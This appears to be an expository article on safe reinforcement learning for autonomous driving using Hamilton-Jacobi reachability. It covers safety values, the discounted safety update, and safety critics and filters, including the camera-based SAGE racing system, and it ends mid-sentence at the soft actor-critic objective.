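# Safe reinforcement learning for driving with Hamilton-Jacobi safety values learned from camera images

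## What a safety value is and how reinforcement learning uses constraints

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a branch of optimal control, the mathematics of steering a moving system towards the best available outcome. It assigns each state of a vehicle a safety value, a number that measures how close the vehicle will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from then on. The value is positive if the vehicle can still avoid failure and negative if it can't. Engineers have applied the method to aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and drone traffic (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, 2017), mostly with explicit equations of motion and a handful of variables. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error, often starts without such equations and doesn't guarantee that the program will avoid failure. In recent years researchers have combined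 the two by training neural networks to learn the safety value from recorded experience, in some cases from camera images, and using the learned value to limit what a driving program may do.

### A car that can only brake

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at up to 8 m/s² and cannot steer. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. If the obstacle is 30 m ahead, full braking leaves the car 5 m short of it, so the safety value is 5 m. If the obstacle is 20 m ahead, the car needs 5 m more than it has, and the safety value is −5 m although it has not hit anything. It will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s or faster, whatever the driver does from now on. (The arithmetic treats the obstacle as something the car can pass through, and counts distance beyond its front face as negative.)

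The distance to the obstacle is the margin function in this example. A margin function $l(x)$ is a number computed from the current state $x$ alone, positive when no constraint is broken and negative when one is. The states with a negative margin make up the failure set. On a track, the natural choice of margin is the distance to the edge. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) uses half the track's width minus the distance from the centreline to the car's centre of gravity.

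The safety value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will occur from state $x$ onwards if the vehicle acts as safely as possible. The states where it is zero or more make up the safe set. For the braking car, with distance $d$ and speed $v$,

$$V(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{16},$$

and the safe set contains every state in which the distance is at least $v^2/16$. That is 6.25 m at 10 m/s and 100 m at 40 m/s. The safety value here takes two numbers as input, a distance and a speed.

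So there is a region between the failure set and the safe set in which nothing has gone wrong yet and nothing can prevent it from going wrong. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods for keeping robots out of trouble, give the example of a drone that is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, raise the same objection to most existing methods for emergency swerves. Those methods judge the present instant, and a car that passes the test can be beyond saving a moment later. Their own margin function covers two dangers at once, collision with the obstacle and loss of control of the chassis, because a swerve that misses the obstacle may still end in a spin. (They count negative numbers as safe, the reverse of the convention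 in Hsu and colleagues.)

Attaching the value to an action is often more useful. $Q(x,u)$ is the smallest margin the vehicle will have if it takes action $u$ now and then acts as safely as possible. Suppose the car 30 m from the obstacle coasts for a tenth of a second. It covers 2 m and still needs 25 m to stop, so $Q$ for coasting is 3 m. $Q$ for full braking is 5 m.

### The equation behind the value

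In general the safety value is a maximum over ways of driving of a minimum over time:

$$V(x) = \max_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; l\big(x(t)\big).$$

Each possible sequence of steering and braking takes the vehicle along a path, and each path has a point where the margin is smallest. The safety value is the largest of these smallest margins across all possible sequences. Because margins are not added up or averaged along a path, large margins at other times cannot make up for a collision.

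Nobody can try every sequence, but dynamic programming avoids the need. The smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest margin from the next state on, whichever is lower. A computer can therefore start at the end of a time horizon, where the value is simply the margin, and work backwards one step at a time. If the time steps shrink towards zero, this recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, write it in this form, with time running from some negative starting point up to 0:

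$$\min\Big\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u),\;\; l(x) - V(x,t) \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,0) = l(x).$$

Its parts are as follows.

- $f(x,u)$ is the rate at which the state changes under action $u$. These are the equations of motion.
- $\nabla V$ is the gradient, which lists how much the value changes with each state variable. Its product with $f$ is the rate at which the value changes as the vehicle moves.
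- The maximum over $u$ selects the action that best preserves the value. This is also how one reads the safest action off a finished solution.
- $\partial V/\partial t$ is the effect of having more or less time left on the clock. It disappears once the horizon is long enough for the value to settle.
- $l(x) - V$ keeps the value from exceeding the present margin.
- The outer minimum being zero means that neither of the two expressions is negative and at least one is zero. Either the closest call is happening now, or it lies ahead and the value stays constant along the safest path towards it.

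The condition $V(x,0)=l(x)$ covers the case of no time left, when the smallest future margin is the present one.

The braking car's value satisfies this equation. The value's gradient is 1 in distance and $-v/8$ in speed. If the driver brakes at $b$, the distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed at rate $b$, so the value changes at rate $-v + vb/8$. At full braking, $b = 8$, this rate is zero. The other expression, $v^2/16$, is never negative, so the equation holds. At $b = 0$ and 20 m/s, the rate is −20, so coasting uses up the car's 5 m in a quarter of a second.

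### The worst case

Real brakes and tyres don't behave exactly as the model predicts, so the full theory adds a disturbance $d$ (not the distance above) to the equations of motion and replaces $\max_u$ with $\max_u \min_d$. The controller picks the action that best preserves the safety value, assuming the disturbance will then lower it as much as its bounds allow. If the braking deceleration could be anywhere between 5 and 8 m/s², the worst case is 5 m/s². The stopping distance then rises to 40 m, and the car 30 m from the obstacle has a safety value of −10 m instead of 5 m.

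The mathematics of safety values comes from the study of pursuit and evasion. Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, showed that a contest with a yes-or-no outcome, such as capture or escape, can be restated as a contest over a quantity, such as the closest distance between the players. In the same way, a safety value replaces "will the car crash?" with "by how much will it miss?" Bansal and colleagues explain that in the game between the controller and a disturbance such as wind, the disturbance has a slight advantage, since at each instant its choice may depend on the controller's. Real gusts don't respond to steering, but one possible gust will be the worst for the chosen steering, and a guarantee has to cover it. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) defines the sign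 precisely. If the value is positive, then for every strategy the disturbance could follow, there is a control that keeps the system within its constraints.

The guarantee fails if the bounds are too narrow to cover conditions such as a patch of ice. If they are too wide, the safe set shrinks until the car can hardly move. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists this excessive caution as one of the method's open problems. For their track car, Sahin and colleagues allow an extra yawing acceleration and an extra sideways velocity, and make the size of both an adjustable input to the safety value.

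### Why a grid cannot hold an image

The standard way to solve the equation is to lay a grid over the state space, store the value at each grid point and step backwards in time. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 51 points per variable, two variables need 2,601 points, four need 6.8 million and six need about 18 billion. Eight, the number in Sahin and colleagues' vehicle model, need about 46 trillion. Chen and colleagues put the practical limit at four or five variables, while Hsu and colleagues and Ganai and colleagues put it at six. If a system's structure allows, it can be split into loosely connected parts that a solver handles separately, and Bansal and colleagues report results obtained this way for a ten-variable quadrotor.

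Faster hardware shortens the computation of the safety value, but the computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that handles a four-variable pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per variable. Earlier solvers typically took minutes to hours, so engineers computed the value in advance and looked it up while the robot ran. The new solver is fast enough to recompute the value whenever the wind or the obstacles change. But with 51 points per variable, the same problem takes 0.22 seconds, about thirteen times as long, which is far too slow for a control loop that runs thirty times a second. Weekly and Bayen write of the exponential growth, "We only move the constants", and they recommend splitting the system or learning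 the value when there are more than four variables.

A camera image contains far too many numbers for this kind of grid. The colour images that Chen and colleagues use for simulated racing are 192 by 144 pixels, or 82,944 numbers each. With only two grid points per number, the total number of points would be about 25,000 digits long. Even after a network has compressed the image and the car's speed into 40 numbers, two points per number would give about a trillion grid points, and a useful grid would need more than two per number.

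Images bring two further difficulties that more memory would not solve. The solver needs the equations of motion $f$, which nobody has for pixels. A single image also doesn't give the full state, because it shows where the edge of the road is but not how fast the car is approaching it. As we have just seen, the same 30 m can be safe or fatal depending on speed. For this racing task, Chen and colleagues supply the speed alongside the image.

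Training a neural network on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the margin and the next state, avoids this problem. The discounted safety update, a modified version of the backward recursion above, makes this training possible. A grid solution approaches the true value as the grid becomes finer, but Hsu and colleagues warn that safety filters built on neural networks come with no guarantees of their own.

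### Rewards, actors and critics

Reinforcement learning treats driving as a Markov decision process. At each step the vehicle is in a state, the policy (a rule that maps states to actions) chooses an action, the environment returns a reward and the vehicle moves to a new state. The reward might be the metres of track covered since the last step. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards,

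$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(x_t,u_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Many of the algorithms used for driving train two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given state and action. After each step, the training program moves the critic's estimate slightly towards a better-informed one, which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It also adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic scores more highly. Training the critic requires only samples of what happened, not the equations of motion.

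The same method can learn a safety value if the critic's target is a minimum of margins instead of a sum of rewards. This critic is called a safety critic, and an actor trained with it only to keep the safety value high is called a safety policy. A separate network, the task policy, is trained for speed or progress.

A simpler safety critic learns from a signal that is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise. Hsu and colleagues note that this tends to learn slowly, because most of the data are zeros and the network learns only from actual failures. The Hamilton-Jacobi approach uses a margin in metres, which is informative at every step, including near misses. I think this is a large part of its practical appeal.

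### Limits on average and limits at every state

The usual way to add safety to this picture is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Alongside the reward there is a cost $c$, for instance 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and the expected total cost has to stay under a limit $\chi$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(x_t,u_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(x_t,u_t)\Big] \le \chi.$$

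The constraint limits only the expected cost. Ignoring the discount, if the limit is 0.001 collisions per trip, a policy that crashes once in a thousand trips satisfies it. A fleet making 10,000 trips a day can then expect ten crashes a day even though every car complies. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes CMDPs because they can permit such rare but catastrophic failures. The expectation also averages over starting states. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) points out that a policy may therefore meet the limit overall and still be unsafe from certain states, such as entering one particular corner at speed.

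The alternative is to require the constraint to hold at every step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such methods, argues that many real constraints have this form. Whether a car is touching another car depends on where it is now, however well it was driven before.

A safety value turns this demand into something a program can check. Chen and colleagues keep the reward objective and replace the cost limit with

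$$V(x) \ge \epsilon,$$

where the threshold $\epsilon$ is zero or a small positive number. The two limits work in opposite directions. Raising $\chi$ permits more failures, while raising $\epsilon$ makes the car keep a larger reserve. There is also a computational gain. The expected cost in a CMDP belongs to the current policy, so it has to be estimated afresh whenever training changes the policy. The safety value assumes the safest possible driving from here on and does not depend on the task policy at all, which means that the two can be trained separately.

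Hsu and colleagues consider expected-cost limits reasonable where uncertainty is high and the stakes are low, as with a robot vacuum cleaner that occasionally bumps into something. They are more sceptical of these limits for cars, because the most dangerous situations are often so unusual that they barely affect an average. The stricter requirement, however, can hold only under stated assumptions about the disturbance, because no state is safe if any disturbance is possible.

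### Overriding actions and shaping the policy

One way to use a safety value is to put a safety filter between the task policy and the vehicle. The filter has a monitor, which evaluates the proposed action, and a means of intervention, which changes the action if necessary. In the simplest version, the vehicle executes the task policy's action if $Q(x,u) \ge \epsilon$ and the safety policy's action otherwise.

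In the earlier example of the car 30 m from the obstacle, suppose the task policy always proposes coasting. With steps of 0.1 s and $\epsilon = 0$, the first proposal has a safety value of 3 m and the second 1 m, so the filter allows both. The third would bring the value to −1 m, so the filter brakes instead, 26 m from the obstacle, and the car stops 1 m short of it. With $\epsilon = 2$, the filter would reject the second proposal and the car would stop 3 m short.

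A switch like this leaves the task policy alone for as long as possible, but the ride can be unpleasant. A policy that keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set triggers one override after another, and Hsu and colleagues warn of chattering, erratic control in this case. A gentler filter chooses the permissible action closest to the one proposed. Sahin and colleagues use this kind of filter, and their safety value takes the vehicle's state, the shape of the track boundaries ahead and the assumed grip as input, but no camera image. Both kinds of filter must finish their check before the next control deadline. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots and vehicles, adds that a filter needs sufficiently recent state estimates and a feasible fallback action.

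A perfect safety filter blocks every action that would take the vehicle out of the largest possible safe set and changes no other action. Oh and colleagues prove that such a filter need not make the driving worse, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. The filter lets every safe action through, so the best safe policy remains available, and only safe actions reach the vehicle, whatever the task policy proposes. A learner that trains and later drives with the same filter can therefore do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails. The theorem also assumes that every training run starts inside the safe set. Hsu and colleagues say that computing a perfect filter is infeasible for most robots of practical interest. A learned filter will block some safe actions and miss some unsafe ones, and the theorem does not quantify the effect of either mistake.

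The safety value can also serve as the cost in a CMDP during training, so that the policy learns to avoid states with a low value. Jiang and colleagues do this for emergency avoidance, using a safety value learned from recordings of extreme driving in a real vehicle. Unlike a plain collision cost, the safety value can be used to penalise the policy for entering a dangerous state before any collision happens. For example, when a car travelling at 20 m/s is 20 m from the obstacle, the collision cost is still zero, but the safety value is already −5 m.

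To enforce the limit, such methods usually subtract a multiple of the excess cost from the reward objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \chi\big),$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ works like a price. It goes up while the policy exceeds the limit and comes down when the policy is within it. A policy trained this way can learn to brake early and smoothly, without a second controller grabbing the wheel. But the constraint is once again an average, now over a more far-sighted quantity, and Zhao and colleagues note that policies trained with soft penalties of this kind may be unsafe while they are still learning. Unless a filter is added as well, nothing checks the finished policy's actions on the road.

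Errors in the learned value affect both uses. If a network overestimates the braking car's safety value by 2 m, a filter with a zero threshold intervenes 2 m too late, and a training cost based on the same network is zero over those 2 m. Setting $\epsilon$ to 2 m would compensate for the error, but the car would brake too early wherever the network was accurate.

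## Learning the safety value where the right answer is known

With $x'$ for the state that follows $x$ under action $u$, the backward recursion from the previous section is

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ l(x),\; \max_{u} V(x') \Big\}.$$

A grid solver starts from $V = l$, but a neural network starts from random weights, so the recursion can settle on a wrong answer. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that any constant below the lowest possible margin satisfies the equation. Suppose all margins lie between −50 and 50 m and the first estimate is −100 m everywhere. The minimum of any margin and −100 is −100, so the update changes nothing and failure continues to look unavoidable from every state.

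### The discounted safety update

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, got rid of the wrong answers by adding a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\, l(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{ l(x),\; \max_{u} V(x') \Big\}.$$

- $l(x)$ is the present margin, which comes from a measurement.
- $\max_u V(x')$ is the current estimate for the best state the vehicle can get to in one step.
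- The minimum of the two is the original recursion.
- The weights $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ mix the recursion with the present margin. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ it ends here, and only the present margin counts. An episode then lasts about 7 steps on average at $\gamma = 0.85$ and 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$.

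To learn from recorded transitions, the training program uses the version with actions. For each transition it computes the target

$$y = (1-\gamma)\, l(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{ l(x),\; \max_{u'} Q(x',u') \Big\},$$

and moves $Q(x,u)$ a little towards $y$. Fisac and colleagues compared values learned this way with analytic and numerical solutions, and then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, about three times as many as a grid can handle.

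The rule is still in use. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate how safe a policy is while it learns its task. Jiang and colleagues base their safety value for emergency swerves on a discounted update that also approaches the exact equation as $\gamma$ goes to 1.

### Why the update converges

Take any two estimates $V$ and $W$, and let $D$ be the largest gap between them at any state. Apply the update to both and compare the results at some state $x$. The term $(1-\gamma)\,l(x)$ is the same in both and cancels, so the new gap is

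$$\gamma\,\Big|\min\{l(x),\max_u V(x')\}-\min\{l(x),\max_u W(x')\}\Big| \;\le\; \gamma\,\Big|\max_u V(x')-\max_u W(x')\Big| \;\le\; \gamma D.$$

The first inequality holds because capping two numbers at the same level cannot move them further apart. For the second, take the action that leads to the state with the highest $V$. The value of $W$ at that state is at most $D$ lower, so the maximum of $W$ is at most $D$ below the maximum of $V$. Swapping $V$ and $W$ gives the same bound in the other direction.

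Each pass over all the states therefore multiplies the gap by $\gamma$ or less. This makes the update a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, a function that the update leaves unchanged, and repeated passes converge to it from any starting estimate. In the example above, the term $(1-\gamma)\,l(x)$ starts to raise the estimate of −100 m on the first pass. With $\gamma = 1$, the gap is only guaranteed not to grow, which is why the original recursion can get stuck.

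This proof applies to exact passes over a complete table of states. A network that learns from samples has no such guarantee, but it still has a single target to learn.

### What discounting costs

The single fixed point only approximates the safety value. Suppose the present margin is 10 and the best next value is −1. The true value is −1, since failure is certain. With $\gamma = 0.85$, the update gives 0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.65, which is positive and so wrongly classifies the state as safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it gives 0.1 − 0.99 = −0.89, which is slightly off but has the right sign.

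The error from discounting can only make the safety value too high, because the update mixes some of $l(x)$ with a minimum that is never larger than $l(x)$. If discounting is interpreted as episodes ending at random, an episode that ends before the crash counts as a success. The discounted safe set therefore contains every safe state, plus some unsafe ones.

The error also grows with the number of steps before the failure. If the margin stays at 10 until a failure with value −1, the discounted value $n$ steps before the failure is $10 - 11\gamma^n$. Even at $\gamma = 0.99$, this is positive ten or more steps before the failure. So the sign in the example above is correct only because the failure is close.

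The last column of the table shows the effect in metres for the braking car from the previous section, which needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. It gives the distance at which the car's discounted value reaches zero, with time steps of 0.1 s.

| $\gamma$ | Value when the margin is 10 and the next value −1 | Passes that guarantee a tenfold smaller error | Distance that counts as safe at 20 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
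| 0.85 | 0.65 | 15 | 8.6 m |
| 0.99 | −0.89 | 230 | 22.9 m |
| 0.999 | −0.989 | 2,302 | 24.8 m |
| 1 | −1 | no guarantee | 25 m |

A filter using the value for $\gamma = 0.85$ would let the car get within 9 m of the obstacle before braking. The discount applies per step, not per second, so a controller that runs ten times as fast needs a $\gamma$ much closer to 1 for the same accuracy.

An earlier rule by Akametalu and colleagues has the same bias, but stronger. In effect, it mixes the future value with the largest margin possible in any state, whereas the 2019 update uses the margin at the present state. If the largest margin is 50, the earlier rule gives 6.65 and −0.49 in the example where the 2019 update gives 0.65 and −0.89. Ganai and colleagues add that learning with the 2019 update can converge faster.

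The bias also depends on the task. Hsu and colleagues (2021) study problems in which the vehicle has to reach a target as well as avoid failure. In these problems, an episode that ends early counts against the vehicle because it has not reached the target yet. The discounted set is therefore always too small, which is safer than being too large. They note that the safety-only update does not have this property.

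### Raising the discount factor during training

Training with a low $\gamma$ is therefore quick and stable but leads to a wrong answer, while training with a high $\gamma$ is slow but leads to a nearly right one. The usual compromise is to start with a low $\gamma$ and raise it towards 1 during training. Each stage starts from the previous stage's solution, so the estimate should already be close by the time the contraction becomes weak. Chen and colleagues raise $\gamma$ from 0.85 to 1 in their Safety Gym and racing experiments.

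Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *λ-Reachability* that a single number, $\gamma$, still controls both the stability and the accuracy of the discounted update. They also find that the update is slow, because information about a failure travels back only one step at a time. Their own rule takes the worst margin over a stretch of the recording of random length before it falls back on the critic's estimate. They trained safety critics with each rule for a simulated humanoid robot walking on flat ground, with the state of its body as input. With $\gamma$ rising from 0.9 to 0.99, the discounted update labelled as safe 49% of the states that led to a loss of balance, compared with 0.2% for their rule.

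Discounting was probably not the main cause of the difference, since a one-step update without discounting did almost as badly, at 47%. All the critics had only 2,000 training steps, and more training might have helped the slower ones. The gap was smaller on the real robot, 45% against 20%.

Two papers from Delft University of Technology criticise the discount. In *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) call it ad hoc because it does not follow from any quantity defined over a whole path. Their criticism has merit, because interpreting the discount in terms of random endings is exact only for a single step. For example, if the margins are 5, then 10, then 0 for good, and $\gamma = 0.5$, the smallest margin in an episode with a random ending is 3.75 on average, but the update gives 5.

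El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the margin itself according to how far in the future it occurs. For the task of avoiding failure, this gives

$$V(x) = \max_{u(\cdot)} \min_{t\ge 0}\; e^{-\lambda t}\, l\big(x(t)\big), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so a state from which failure is unavoidable keeps a negative value however strong the discount is. The corresponding update is still a contraction. In the example with a margin of 10 and a next value of −1, the update gives −0.85 with a discount factor of 0.85 and −0.99 with a factor of 0.99.

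Over an unlimited horizon, the factor $e^{-\lambda t}$ shrinks every positive margin to zero, so all safe states have the value 0, whether the car has 1 m to spare or 50 m. The method in the other Delft paper also gives every safe state the value 0. This is enough to draw the boundary of the safe set, but a filter with a threshold $\epsilon$ above zero also needs the size of the margin. The 2019 update keeps that information but puts the boundary slightly in the wrong place.

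### Two systems with known answers

Before turning to racing, Chen and colleagues tried the update on two systems simple enough to solve exactly. In both, the safety critic receives the true state instead of camera images. The state is two numbers in one system and three in the other.

The first system, the double integrator, is a particle on a line with position $x$ and velocity $v$:

$$\dot{x} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = a, \qquad a \in [-1,1].$$

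The particle must stay between $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. This is the same problem as the braking car, but with a wall at each end. At full braking the particle needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop, so when it moves to the right it is safe exactly if $1 - x \ge v^2/2$. At $x = 0$ the highest safe speed is about 1.41.

The second is Dubins' car, a standard model of a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer:

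$$\dot{x} = \cos\phi, \qquad \dot{y} = \sin\phi, \qquad \dot{\phi} = u, \qquad u \in [-1,1].$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the position, $\phi$ is the heading and $u$ is the turning rate. In this test the car has to reach a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with any heading, and has nothing to avoid. The steering is therefore chosen to minimise the value instead of maximising it, and an overestimate is now the cautious error. In this section, only the double integrator tests safety in the sense used elsewhere in this field, though a later section uses Dubins' car for avoidance, with images as input.

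Chen and colleagues generated the training data with a policy that acts at random. This makes the task harder because the critic has to estimate what would happen under the best possible control from data on random actions. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 units for the double integrator and three of 64, 64 and 32 for Dubins' car. Training took 25,000 and 50,000 steps, respectively. They repeated each run with five random seeds and compared the critics' outputs with the exact answer on a mesh of states.

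They measured each critic by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). For the particle, this is the probability that a critic gives a randomly chosen safe state a better score than a randomly chosen unsafe one. A perfect critic scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They chose AUROC because it does not require a threshold between safe and unsafe, and one rival critic's results depended heavily on where that threshold was set.

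### Two critics that estimate the probability of failure

The rivals are critics of the simpler kind mentioned earlier, which learn from a failure signal $C(x)$ of 1 or 0. The first comes from safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), a method that Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, designed for robots that practise where failures do little harm and then move on to riskier tasks. Its critic satisfies

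$$Q_C(x,u) = C(x) + \big(1-C(x)\big)\,\gamma\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q_C(x',u')\big],$$

where the policy under evaluation chooses the next action $u'$. Without the discount this would be the probability of ever failing. With it, distant failures fade. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain failure ten steps ahead counts as 0.35, and one fifty steps ahead as 0.005. In theory any number above zero means danger, but a network never outputs exactly zero for a safe state, so the user has to pick a cut-off.

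The second rival is the Conservative Safety Critic (CSC), which deliberately overestimates the probability of failure. It minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_C(x,u)-y_C\big)^2\Big] \;-\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,u\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(x,u)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,u)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_C(x,u)\big]\Big),$$

with $y_C = C(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q_C(x',u')]$. $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the recorded data and $\pi$ for the policy under evaluation. The first part fits the estimate to its target, much as SQRL does. The second part raises the estimated risk of the actions that $\pi$ would choose, relative to the actions in the data. The reasoning is that the critic knows least about actions the recordings seldom contain, so it should treat them as more dangerous. The number $\alpha$ sets how strong this effect is, and at $\alpha = 0$ the objective is that of SQRL.

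Chen and colleagues tuned both comparison methods, SQRL and CSC, starting from the settings in the original papers. For SQRL, a discount factor of 0.9 worked better than the original 0.7. For CSC, the best $\alpha$ was 0.01, the smallest of the four values they tried and far below the original 0.5, so the added caution apparently did not help.

The critic trained with the discounted safety update reached an AUROC close to 1 on both systems, and the five runs hardly differed. SQRL did reasonably well on the double integrator but not on Dubins' car, and CSC did worse than SQRL throughout.

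AUROC depends only on how the values are ranked, so adding 0.5 to every value wouldn't change it. But a safety filter compares the value with a fixed threshold, so a high AUROC doesn't rule out the optimistic bias of discounting. Plots of the learned and exact values are more reassuring, since the two boundaries differ only slightly.

### How fair the comparison was

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the critics in this comparison learned from different information. The reachability critic received the distance $l(x)$ at every step, whereas SQRL and CSC received only a signal of whether a failure had occurred. Chen and colleagues concede that their update assumes more, but argue that distances may be more practical to learn from than collisions, because cars with driver assistance increasingly carry sensors that measure them.

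That is a good argument for using distances, but it does not show that the update itself is better, because without distances the discounted safety update and SQRL's rule are the same. If the margin is −1 at a failure and 0 everywhere else, so that $l = -C$, the discounted safety update gives −1 at a failure and $\gamma$ times the next value everywhere else. With the sign reversed, this is SQRL's equation for a deterministic system, which both test systems are. So the gap between these two critics must come from the distance signal, along with differences in settings such as the discount factor. The discounted safety update contributes a way to use distances, which SQRL's equation lacks.

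The critics also had help that a real vehicle would not get. To compute its targets, each one needs to know what the safest controller would do next, and Chen and colleagues supplied that controller from the exact solution. The reachability target was

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma \min\big\{l(x),\,Q(x',\pi_S^*(x'))\big\},$$

where $\pi_S^*$ is the optimal safety policy. For a race car nobody has this policy, and the racing system has to learn one alongside the critic. The authors did check on the double integrator whether the learned critic could teach such a policy. Inside the safe set, the direction in which the critic's value rises with the action always pointed towards the correct action.

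The critic did not learn the safety values outside the safe set, so there were no learned values to check there. Episodes stopped at the first failure, which left too little data from that region in the recordings. This hardly affected the test, since a critic can rank unsafe states below safe ones without estimating how unsafe they are. It matters more when a gust or a patch of ice pushes a vehicle out of the safe set. The vehicle could still use the true safety value to choose the action that leads to the mildest failure, but the learned value is unreliable there.

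## The SAGE racing system and its front camera

Chen and colleagues built their safety critic for SAGE, a system that drives a simulated full-size race car using only a front camera image and the car's speed. Because no exact solution is available, SAGE has to learn to drive safely while still learning how safe each state is.

*Learn-to-Race* (Herman, Francis and colleagues, 2021) released the benchmark on which the system drives, along with a simulator from the vehicle maker Arrival and models of real circuits. At each step the driving program sends two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for acceleration, where negative acceleration means braking. An attempt fails if two wheels leave the drivable area or the car makes too little progress. The default reward gives points for progress along the track and deducts points for leaving it.

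### From an image to forty numbers

SAGE first compresses the 192 by 144 pixel image into a latent vector of 32 numbers. The network that does this is half of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together. For an image $I$, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each of the 32 numbers. The decoder receives a vector $z$ drawn from that distribution and produces a reconstruction $\hat I(z)$. In its usual form, training minimises

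$$\big\| I - \hat I(z) \big\|^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\,|\,I)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises differences between the encoder's distribution $q$ and a standard normal distribution. This penalty tends to give similar images similar vectors.

The reconstruction error weights all pixels equally, but sky, grass and asphalt fill most of the frame, while the road edge is a thin line. An encoder can therefore reproduce the image quite well and still put the edge in slightly the wrong place, which is a problem for driving. Chen and colleagues refined their encoder on road boundaries, which should reduce the error in the edge's position. The speed adds another 8 numbers, and the resulting 40 form the state $x$ that every other part of the system uses.

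An earlier version of the SAGE paper, *Safety-aware Policy Optimisation for Autonomous Racing* (2021), describes the safety value as learned "directly on vision context", but the safety critic receives the embedding rather than the pixels, so it cannot use anything the encoder has discarded. The result is still impressive, because forty variables are far more than a grid solver can handle.

Some of what determines the car's safety is missing from both the image and the speed. A car whose rear wheels have begun to slide can produce the same image at the same speed as one with full grip. Suppose half the cars that produce a certain input have a safety value of 8 m and the other half −1 m. A critic trained to minimise squared error would output the average, 3.5 m, for all of them, which is dangerously high for the half at −1 m. In *Learn 2 Rage*, Mares, Podgorski and Reid (2024) also gave their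 own racing agent the change in the latent vector since the previous frame. This adds some information about motion but doesn't reveal everything about the tyres.

SAGE's margin function $l(x)$ is the true distance to the road edge, and the learning target requires it at every step. The camera doesn't supply this distance either. The simulator computes it from the car's exact position and a map of the track. After training, the car can drive with only the camera and the speed. But a real car without a map and precise positioning couldn't train the critic, or correct it later on a new track, unless another sensor measured the distance.

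### Two policies and a switch

SAGE trains a safety policy with the safety critic and, separately, a task policy for speed. The task policy learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r(x_t,u_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x_t)\big)\Big)\Big],$$

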